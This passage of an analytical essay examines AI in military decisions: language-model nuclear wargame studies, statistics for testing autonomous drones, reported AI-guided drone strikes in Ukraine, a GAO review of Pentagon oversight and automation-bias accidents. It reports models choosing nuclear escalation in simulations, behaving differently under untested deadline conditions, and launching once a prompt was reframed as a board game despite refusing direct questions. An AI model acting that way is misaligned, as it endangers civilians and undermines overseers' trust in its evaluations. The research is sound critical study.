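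A machine's lack of emotion could be a weakness in a crisis. Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, thinks intense fear influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) suggests that the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, may rest partly on horror at what they do. If so, a machine without emotions might not fully inherit it. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, add that leaders in a crisis often need to imagine the opponent's position, grasp non-material costs, and slow things down. Jacobs reports in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* that Tong Zhao, a researcher at Princeton, suspects the problem goes beyond a lack of fear and that AI models may not understand stakes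 as people do.

Payne also suggests that luck may explain why every crisis between nuclear-armed great powers has ended without nuclear use, since they have had the weapons for only about 80 years. Proud Prophet, an American wargame with human players held in the same year as Petrov's alarm, ended in a nuclear exchange. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) reports that the result shocked the participants and helped turn American policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation. The players escalated when nobody was in real danger, and their shock may have made real leaders more careful.

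Historical cases like these can't separate the effect of fear from other influences, but they give reason to doubt that removing emotion improves every kind of decision. To study how a machine without emotions would choose, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Payne had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play a nuclear crisis game. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The models led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

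On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, and predicted the opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal of what it would do and a private action, which did not have to match the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. They had 30 possible actions, ranging from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

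In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed what Payne calls the threshold of tactical nuclear use, meaning smaller nuclear weapons used against military targets. The first three rows of the table show the share of each model's games in which it went that far or further. The last two rows exclude games a model played against itself.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
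| Crossed the tactical threshold | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of threats against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Games won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Games won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The figures for tactical use may be somewhat too high because Payne counts every action at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the higher steps are threats to destroy cities, which a model can make without firing anything. In one game, Claude described such a threat as staying below actual nuclear use.

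The models never chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Their mildest action, returning their forces to where they had been before the crisis, made up only 6.9% of their choices. When a model crossed the tactical nuclear threshold, its opponent became less aggressive only 18% of the time, so firing a nuclear weapon to frighten the other side into backing down usually failed.

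### What deadlines and accidents did

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it crossed the tactical threshold only 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With one, it crossed the threshold every time and won most games. In one game with a deadline, it showed restraint for 18 turns and then chose multiple nuclear strikes on the 19th. An army that had tested it only without deadlines might have thought it was safe.

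Payne suspects that OpenAI's safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this reluctance. But he acknowledges that the deadlines came with different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of time from that of the story. In one story, the leader was told that whoever struck first would probably survive and whoever hesitated would face annihilation. In another, the leader was told that all options must be considered when the alternative was the nation's destruction. A person who believed these stories might well have escalated too.

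GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times by accident. To imitate confusion and technical failure, Payne gave each nuclear-level action, from nuclear signalling upwards, a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that would raise it by one to three steps. In one game GPT-5.2 chose a final warning, and an accident turned it into all-out war. In the other it chose strikes that it described as strictly limited to military targets, and an accident raised them three steps to an attack on cities. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, in the story whose premise was that only decisive nuclear action could prevent destruction.

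The simulation added accidents to 86% of the games. Jacobs presents this figure as the models choosing actions that went beyond their own reasoning, but the models did not choose the accidents, so the figure is not evidence that they make slips. The accidents do show that a cautious choice is worth little if the machinery that carries it out can fail, or if the opponent cannot recognize an accident.

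The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough gain won the game. Making a concession therefore usually meant losing territory. A threat against cities counted for much less until one side had crossed the tactical threshold, so players had a reason to cross it. Nuclear strikes wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not count in deciding who won. Wiener worried about a similar problem, a war game whose score differs from what a country wants.

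Still, the rules don't fully explain how far a crisis escalates. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a story about protecting allies, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When Claude played Gemini in the same story, the crisis escalated to threats against cities within 16 turns.

### A benchmark with very little nuclear use

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reported a very different result. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of which asked how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate in a crisis. The rest concerned arms control, stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons, and whether to build them.

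The researchers varied which country the model advised and sometimes added sentences about a threat to its survival. They gave each version to eight models five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons.

Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats far more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. These threats may matter more than the rare recommendations to strike, since seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear use, and a model is more likely to advise than to launch. A model that often suggests nuclear threats could make them seem normal to the people it advises.

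The models were also inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time would give it in all five runs about 44% of the time (0.85^5). For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked once and got "threaten conventional force" might have got "threaten nuclear force" by asking again.

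This counts against the claim that machines treat similar cases alike. The researchers used a setting that allows a fair amount of randomness, and an army could choose one that allows less. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers, yet it recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers. It also recommended no escalation most often.

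Changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than adding frightening sentences. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The added sentences raised a model's rate by at most about 8 percentage points. Some differences between countries may be reasonable because their nuclear policies differ. For example, some answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

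Scale AI did not test people on the NDM Bench scenarios, so the benchmark can't show whether models are more or less careful than human advisers. *Introducing NDM Bench* (Scale AI, 2026) also warns against using the results to rank models for nuclear decision support.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the gap arises because Payne reports the share of games that included a nuclear strike, while Jensen and colleagues report the share of answers that recommended one. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players made about 31 choices in each. If every choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, then 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47%, of the games would include at least one. To reach 95% of games, the chance per choice would have to be about 9%. The difference in behaviour is therefore much smaller than "95% against 2%" suggests, though it is still large.

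The rest probably has a lot to do with the models' goals and whether an opponent was pushing back. In the benchmark, a model answers a single question and nothing happens afterwards, whereas in Payne's game it can lose ground for 15 turns to a rival that keeps escalating. GPT-5.2 makes the comparison easier because it was tested in both studies and in a third by Rian Touchent, a researcher in France. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a game in which launching guaranteed victory and the other side could not retaliate.

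| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues | Touchent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Many turns against another model | One question | The last round of a board game |
| Objective | Prevail in a crisis that punishes weakness | Recommend a course of action | Win |
| Can the other side retaliate? | Yes | Depends on the scenario | No |
| GPT-5.2's nuclear use | Crossed the tactical threshold in 64% of its games | Under 2% of escalation answers | 100% of runs in English |

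GPT-5.2 looks very cautious if you see only the second column, but too dangerous to trust with a weapon if you see only the last.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) tested the role of objectives more directly by having AI players lead two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own aims, and again when Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

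This suggests that the objective matters more than the weapons available. However, League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could propose any move instead of choosing from a list. They admit that they don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, instead blame the training text, which they say contains much about coercion and the uses of nuclear weapons and relatively little about calming a crisis. Both explanations could be right, because a model told to win may draw on the strategies most common in its training text.

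RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes other simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses and bargaining amid severe damage.

### The same decision in Japanese

A model's objective does not fully explain its behavior. Touchent tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, and found that models with the same objective behaved differently and that some changed their decision depending on the language. In his game, a model advises a country called Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, against Beta, which has none. Touchent wrote the first nine rounds in advance, and the model makes the final move.

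The instructions mention only strategy, not civilians or ethics. In one version Alpha will lose unless it launches, in another the two sides are evenly matched, and in the third Alpha is already winning. Each model made each decision 30 times in every language. The table gives launch rates in English and then in Japanese for four of the models.

| | Alpha is losing | The sides are level | Alpha is winning |
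|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97%, then 90% | 93%, then 17% | 40%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90%, then 43% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 100% | 53%, then 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, then 100% | 100%, then 93% | 100%, then 97% |

To find out whether the language of the instructions or of the reasoning mattered more, Touchent gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt in the version where Alpha was winning. The model launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% of the time when told to reason in Japanese. The instruction to reason at length in English raised the rate from 40% to 93%, so more reasoning did not make the model more careful.

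In Japanese, Claude often mentioned a moral cost or millions of lives, although neither was in the prompt. Such words were associated with restraint in English too. Sonnet launched in 1 of 13 runs when its English reasoning about the winning position included moral words, and in 11 of 17 when it didn't. Touchent does not claim that the words caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

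Launching was always the logical move in this game, if "logical" means most certain to achieve the stated goal. When a model held back, its choice depended on something the goal left out. People who want a machine to show restraint therefore need to make it pursue its goal less single-mindedly or give it a better goal.

The results don't show that the other models would really kill millions of people. Touchent called the exercise a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, and nobody dies in a board game. But a planning tool might also present a real war as a set of scores and options, and it would be worrying if a change of presentation were enough to stop a model from refusing.

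### Fewer than fifty extra words

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is premature because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They ran a wargame in which a small model, Mistral-7B, controlled eight countries for 14 days. They ran each version of the game ten times and scored each country's actions from −2, for steps such as starting peace talks, to 60, for nuclear escalation.

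The average score was 6.37 at the model's most random setting. Making its choices less random lowered the average to 3.33, a fall of 48%. Asking it to write private thoughts about ways to reduce the risk before it acted lowered the average to 2.76, a fall of 57%, and eliminated nuclear actions. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation lowered the score by only 8%.

These are large effects for such small changes, though they come from one small model. Less escalation is also not necessarily better judgment. The experiment did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a country that always gave in would get an excellent score. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was restrained and its opponents took advantage of it every time.

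If fewer than fifty words can halve a model's escalation, a careless or ambitious officer could probably increase it just as easily, as League and Dawson did by giving Red an objective. The machine's judgment in a crisis would then depend heavily on whoever wrote its instructions, perhaps months earlier and with a different crisis in mind.

### Comparisons with human experts

Elbaum and Panter based their game on a 2024 experiment by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* found that all five models studied escalated in ways that were difficult to predict. The models tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base escalated most. It was also the only model without further training on people's ratings of its answers, so such training may have made the others more restrained.

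Payne's and Touchent's experiments had no human players for comparison. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario, and did not respond meaningfully to differences between opponents. Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options. The study is therefore some evidence against the claim that machines stay calmer than people, but it doesn't show whether people or models would be more careful with a nuclear weapon.

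Developers have since released newer models than those in these experiments. Semafor had already pointed out in *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (March 2026) that Payne had not used the companies' best models and that his scenarios were extreme. Newer models may judge better, but there is little evidence yet. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, an informal test published on his blog, Fitoussi (2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the enemy civilians were Chinese and in none of 32 when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5, from the same company and generation, did not show this pattern, so a result for one model may not apply even to closely related models.

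### What a fair comparison would need

To compare human and machine judgment fairly, researchers would have to give both the same crises, information, time to decide and choices. Those choices would have to include waiting and asking for another sensor reading, which the benchmark did not offer. Researchers would also have to test many officers, because experts often disagree, and run each model many times, with prompts in different wordings and languages.

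The score would have to count both missed attacks and false alarms mistaken for attacks. Suppose a test includes 1,000 missile alarms, of which 10 are real, as in the calculation about Petrov. A machine that classified every alarm as false would be right 99% of the time but miss every attack. Another machine might identify 9 of the 10 attacks but mistake 50 false alarms for attacks, while officers identify 7 attacks and mistake 5 false alarms for attacks. If the state must launch within minutes or lose its missiles, it may prefer the second machine. If its submarines can retaliate the next day, a missed warning does it much less harm, and it should prefer the officers.

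The test should also include officers who use a machine's advice, since armies are most likely to use these models that way. However, officers who simply accept the advice would add little.

Pressure is the hardest part to reproduce. Researchers can keep officers awake, surround them with noise and give them two minutes to answer. But League and Dawson point out that wargames give players a strong bias towards action that real life does not, and the players always know that nobody will die. Petrov had reason to think that missiles might land within half an hour. A test without that fear cannot show whether it makes an officer panic or check again, which is what people disagree about.

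## Can a weapon's reliability be shown before it is trusted?

A drone that recognises tanks is easier to test than a language model that judges a nuclear crisis. Testers can drive tanks and lorries past the drone, count its mistakes and repeat the run with much the same result, whereas a language model may change its answer from one run to the next. To have good reason to trust the drone, an army needs to know how often it attacks the wrong thing in the conditions where it will be used. These mistakes must be rare for the drone to be acceptable, and showing that they are rare takes a great many trials.

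### Thirty thousand clean trials

Suppose a drone has a probability *p* of wrongly attacking any civilian vehicle it encounters. If the encounters are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A drone that wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian vehicles it encounters would get through 100 such encounters without a mistake about 37% of the time. A clean record over 100 encounters is therefore weak evidence that a drone's error rate is below 1%.

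Statisticians often ask for 95% confidence, which here means that a drone with an unacceptable failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of completing every trial without a failure. For small *p*, the formula above is close to *e*^(−*pn*), which falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. So after *n* trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

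| Encounters without a mistake | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the drone makes one mistake, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need about 47,000 encounters to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. If engineers then correct the fault, the drone has new software, and strictly the count should restart from zero.

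An error rate of 1 in 10,000 is not a very demanding standard. At that rate, a drone that encountered 1,200 civilians during six hours over a busy street would wrongly attack someone on about one mission in eight.

Only encounters in which the drone could have made the mistake count as trials. On a country road with one civilian vehicle every two hours, 30,000 encounters would take 120,000 half-hour missions. Over the busy street, 25 missions would be enough if the encounters were independent, but they probably aren't. Simulation is much faster, since a program can generate a million lorries overnight. But the simulated lorries differ only in ways the programmers thought of, so simulation can miss the unforeseen conditions that often cause the worst mistakes.

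### When the enemy chooses the conditions

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of what the drone will encounter in war. Defense One reported in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles did well until testers gave it images from a different angle. It was then right only about 25% of the time, although its confidence scores were about 90%. A safeguard that holds fire below a confidence threshold would not have caught many of these errors.

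An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose a certain tarpaulin pattern makes the software mistake a lorry for a rocket launcher half the time, and only one lorry in 100,000 carries it. There is a 74% chance that none of the 30,000 lorries in the trials has this pattern. It adds only 1 in 200,000 to the average failure rate, so the testers could reasonably ignore it even if they knew about it. But an enemy who discovers the pattern can put it on every lorry in the district to divert drones from its launchers, which raises the failure rate there to 50%.

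Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare among the ways an enemy can distort what an AI system observes. Conditions can also change without enemy interference. American Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, when there were far more friendly aircraft in the sky than enemy missiles.

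### A thousand copies of the same mistake

Suppose an army sends out a thousand drones every morning, and each encounters one civilian vehicle. If each drone has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking the vehicle it encounters, the army will attack an average of one civilian vehicle a day and hardly ever more than five.

Now suppose the drones make mistakes on only one morning in a thousand, when frost and low sun make every vehicle look like a troop carrier. They destroy a thousand vehicles that morning before anyone understands what is happening, yet the average is still one vehicle a day.

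Testing would probably not reveal this. An army that flew a thousand drones on each of 30 mornings would collect 30,000 encounters and have a 97% chance of seeing no bad morning. Its testers might announce a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, when the true average is ten times higher. But they have only 30 independent trials, one for each morning, so the 3/*n* rule shows only that fewer than about 10% of mornings are bad. The busy street has the same problem, because the 1,200 people on one afternoon share the same light and weather.

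Soldiers share training and orders, so they share some errors, but a thousand soldiers are unlikely to all make the same mistake about a thousand different lorries. An army can reduce the danger of its drones all making the same mistake by testing them in many places and seasons and by sending out ten before it sends a thousand. Using different software in different drones might also help, although two programs trained on the same pictures may have the same weakness.

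### When the software changes after the test

A system that keeps learning after deployment could adapt to snow after a few days of fighting in it. It could also learn from misleading data the enemy supplies and begin to treat a certain kind of civilian van as a military vehicle.

A certificate covers the version of a system that was tested. If a drone changes its own software every night, the 30,000 clean trials were run on a version that no longer exists. Ordinary updates cause a milder form of the same problem. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that armed forces built their rules for buying and approving weapons around hardware, but that a drone may now receive an update within a week that greatly expands what it can do.

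Engineers can save recordings of old encounters and run each new version of the software through them in a few hours. This catches many faults that an update introduces. But if they keep adjusting the software until it passes, it may get better at handling those recordings and nothing else, so someone would have to keep a second set that the engineers can't see. Recordings also can't include tactics the enemy hasn't invented yet. In Homeland Security Newswire, the researcher Ayeza Areej therefore calls for limits on where adaptive weapons may operate, continuous monitoring, and a reliable way to switch them off when their behaviour changes.

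### Hitting a target and choosing one

Few figures on accuracy in the field are public. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported a comparison from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven, the Pentagon's system for recognising targets in images. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, which fell to around 30% in snow. Image recognition has improved since then, so the gap may have narrowed or reversed, but no newer comparison of this kind seems to be public. The percentages also leave out how often the soldiers or Maven mistook something else for a tank. Mistaking a lorry for a tank can be worse than missing a chance to attack a real one, because it may kill the lorry's driver.

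The best-known figures from Ukraine measure how often drones hit a target that a human operator has already marked. Many drones there have terminal guidance, software that completes the final approach even if the pilot has lost the video feed. In 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Washington think tank CSIS, estimated that terminal guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. These figures are rough and don't come from a controlled trial, but even half the improvement would be large.

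It shows that software can be much better than a pilot at reaching a target that a person has already chosen, but not whether software would have chosen the right target. Outlook India reported that operators of new Ukrainian interceptors similarly select an incoming drone and order the attack, and the interceptor can then complete it.

Suppose an army sends out 100 drones that choose their own targets, and 10 of them choose civilian vehicles. If 15% hit what they aim at, they destroy an average of 13.5 military vehicles and 1.5 civilian ones. If better guidance raises the hit rate to 75%, they destroy 67.5 military vehicles and 7.5 civilian ones. The army destroys five times as many targets, but one in ten is still civilian. A high hit rate is therefore no evidence that a drone can safely choose what to attack, and it makes each wrong choice more likely to kill someone.

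### The strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that AI had guided the drone without a pilot. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, Ukrainian experts believe operators programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it then picked its final target itself, probably propane tanks.

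The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones and photographed a small computer inside each. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reported that Nvidia, the American chip company, confirmed from the photographs that these were its Jetson Orin modules. This is stronger evidence than outsiders had when TechRadar noted that no independent laboratory had publicly confirmed which chip a recovered Molniya drone contained.

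But the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Almost everything known about how that drone worked comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. They said it flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, and it had no antenna for receiving an operator's commands. They also said its computer was unencrypted and contained pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of object it had been trained to attack. Russia has not publicly confirmed that the drone chose its own target.

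A missing antenna doesn't prove that a drone chooses its targets, because the drone might be following a programmed route. *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, Antena 3's Romanian account of the investigation, adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia chip. Bondar called the Nvidia module the best evidence that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a drone could also use such a computer to stay on course by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile in August. The drone's code would be much better evidence that it selected its own target, but the public has only the Ukrainian description of that code.

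This description is plausible and fits other reports. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Ukrainian technical analysis of another Russian model, the V2U, which also lacked the parts an operator would need to control it. CSIS inferred from this and from the drones' behaviour that the V2U was moving towards full autonomy. But Ukrainian experts told the newspaper that some V2U tests involved only the last stage of an attack. Gwara Media (2026) reports that an adviser to Ukraine's president said AI-controlled V2U drones attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, but this claim also comes from only one side.

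Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely right, the strike is weak evidence about how well machines choose targets. The drone failed to get round a building, hit a wall and exploded before it reached the tanks. Its software may have recognised the tanks perfectly but steered badly. People had already chosen to attack a petrol station in a city, so a drone that worked as intended might have killed more civilians.

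Nobody outside Russia knows the failure rate either. Ukrainian experts say that test flights of AI-guided Molniya drones began in May and that some didn't explode. Estimating a failure rate would require knowing how many flew, which target each selected and which it should have selected.

Ukraine has provided little more about its own tests. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, said that a fully autonomous system had attacked fuel depots and military equipment in occupied Crimea without killing any civilians. If the drones made 60 flights and passed one civilian they might have attacked on each, a perfect record would show only that the failure rate was probably below 5%. If they flew over empty depots at night, the flights would not have tested whether they avoid attacking civilians.

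### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

A report in June 2026 said that Ukrainian drones had killed Russian soldiers without human control during a test around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal, someone switched ten drones to what the report called "Terminator mode". Near the town of Chasiv Yar, the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked.

The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and officially has no systems that select and attack targets without a person. Kokhanovskyy may be in a good position to know, but the story makes his industry's products look advanced. Unlike in Zaporizhzhia, there are no published photographs of the hardware to check his account against.

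If he is right, the test shows that somebody was willing to let drones hunt people. It doesn't show whether the drones could tell soldiers from civilians, because there may have been no civilians nearby, or whether they would have held fire on a soldier who was surrendering. Even if ten drones made no mistakes, their failure rate could still be about 26%.

Small Wars Journal warns that a drone with no data link may leave no video or operator's log, because it sends nothing back and then blows itself up. An army that wants to learn from such attacks would need another drone to film them or a recorder that survives the explosion. Otherwise it could make thousands of attacks and collect almost no evidence about whether they were right.

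### What the Pentagon's watchdog found

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's AI work on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials about ten projects out of more than 300, including software that identifies targets, processes surveillance and supports tactical decisions, to find out whether the teams followed six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. The principles call for oversight, verification and monitoring.

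According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, the ten officials gave these answers:

- six said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in the field;
- four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the principles;
- three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the project once it was in use.

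The three who didn't know about monitoring are more worrying than the six who identified risks, since a team that looks for risks should find some. Tests can't cover every condition of a future war, so an army has to keep checking a system after troops receive it.

The review covered only ten projects, though, and the GAO selected them, so the results don't show that 40% of the Pentagon's AI projects ignore the principles. Some of the ten were still at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The principles are also guidance, not binding rules. The GAO asked about procedures rather than how often each system makes mistakes, so a project's paperwork may not show how well its system works.

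The findings about staff are harder to dismiss. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled three of the ten posts in the division that helps teams apply the principles, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council meant to share methods between parts of the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reported that, during this gap, four of these parts had run into problems that a joint discussion could have eased. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing, but had done neither by 22 October.

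Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued in January that moving too slowly was a greater risk to national security than "the impacts of imperfect alignment". This may be true of some systems, such as those defending a base against a drone attack already under way. But an army doesn't know how large those impacts are until it has tested the system. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI and operationally effective AI should be considered the same thing. He is right at least about testing, since the same trials show whether a drone attacks farmers or misses tanks.

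### Nobody tests a soldier 30,000 times

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that no army requires this much evidence about its soldiers. A recruit goes on patrol after some months of training, though no one has shown that he will wrongly shoot fewer than one civilian in 10,000. An army that required such evidence could not deploy anyone. It seems unfair to reject a machine for lacking evidence that has never existed for human soldiers.

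Some experts argue that future weapons should be required to carry AI, according to Antena 3. A weapon with a camera has a chance to avoid a bus, even if it sometimes fails, whereas an unguided shell has none. This is a good argument for software that can cancel an attack, but a weaker one for software that searches for targets over a wide area, because gunners can measure how far their shells usually land from the aiming point and aim at least that far from the bus.

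The comparison with soldiers is fair, and Arkin's standard requires only that machines do better than people. But armies rely on soldiers partly because everyone has long experience of how people behave. An officer knows that a tired sentry may fire too early, and can tell from a short conversation that someone is confused about his orders. Nobody has similar experience of software that misclassifies a tarpaulin as a rocket launcher. An officer may therefore learn more about a soldier than about a drone from a few hundred trials.

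Comparing a machine with soldiers may also take as many trials as testing it against an absolute standard. The table shows roughly how many encounters soldiers and machines would each need for an 80% chance of detecting that the machine makes half as many mistakes, at the usual level of statistical significance.

| Soldiers' error rate | Machine's error rate | Encounters needed for each |
|---|---|---|
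| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 47,000 |

An army could show fairly quickly that a machine does better than soldiers at tasks where soldiers often make mistakes, as they may when they have two seconds to judge a speeding car. This would take far longer for tasks where soldiers rarely make mistakes. The case for autonomous weapons is therefore easiest to prove in the situations where its defenders think it is strongest.

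### The data that would settle it

An army should test targeting software by comparing its decisions with soldiers' decisions about the same encounters, without putting anyone in danger. It could use drone recordings from ordinary missions and have the soldiers and software decide separately whether to attack. People independent of the manufacturer would then find out what each vehicle or person really was. Identifying them would be slow and sometimes impossible, but without it the testers would know only how often the software's decisions matched the soldiers'.

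The records would need to include every encounter, not only attacks, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the failures alone. They would also need to list wrong attacks and missed targets separately, and give the software version, weather, place and the software's certainty figure for each encounter. Testers could then check whether the certainty figures are accurate and count how many different towns and mornings the 30,000 encounters came from.

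Such data could probably establish the reliability of a gun that fires at missiles over an empty sea, but for a drone that hunts people in towns, the results would hold only as long as the war resembled the test. An army should therefore also pay a team to attack the weapon with paint, smoke, decoys and false signals. This would show how long a determined enemy needs to find a failure, though it wouldn't produce a failure rate, because the team looks for failures instead of sampling them at random. If the team finds one in two days using supplies from a hardware shop, the weapon's pre-war record will be of little use by the end of the war's first week.

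## Does a human in the loop really decide?

An army that can't show its targeting software is reliable may still use it if a person has to approve each attack. This safeguard works only if the person notices when the software is wrong. The best-known threat to it is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when their own evidence should make them doubt it. People also reject machines that are right, which researchers call algorithm aversion, and both mistakes have killed people.

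### Two crews, two opposite mistakes

On 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet:

1. The battery's radar detected the Tornado as it returned to its base in Kuwait.
2. The software classified it as an enemy missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The electronic check that should have shown it was friendly failed.
3. The crew had very little time, because a real missile would soon have hit them.
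4. They accepted the classification and let the engagement proceed.

Both airmen died. On 2 April another Patriot engagement killed the pilot of a US Navy jet after a similar error. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents to a cascade of human and machine failures, which began with an error in the automated system and worsened because of an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. The crews' trust was therefore only part of the problem. If a crew has no evidence except the machine's label, accepting the label isn't bias, and asking the crew to approve it adds no protection.

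The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats:

1. An Iranian airliner took off from an airport that military aircraft also used.
2. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the airliner as it climbed.
3. Members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might.
4. The captain believed them and fired, killing all 290 people on board.

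*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further, stating that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner. Even without that claim, the height readings contradicted what the crew believed.

Training that only made people more sceptical of machines might have stopped a Patriot crew from shooting down the Tornado, but it would have made the Vincennes disaster more likely, because that crew already trusted its machine too little. A useful reviewer disagrees with the machine mainly when it is wrong, as Petrov did when he rejected the satellite warning in 1983. Two disasters can't show how often people manage this, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew correctly accepts the machine's label for a target.

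### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

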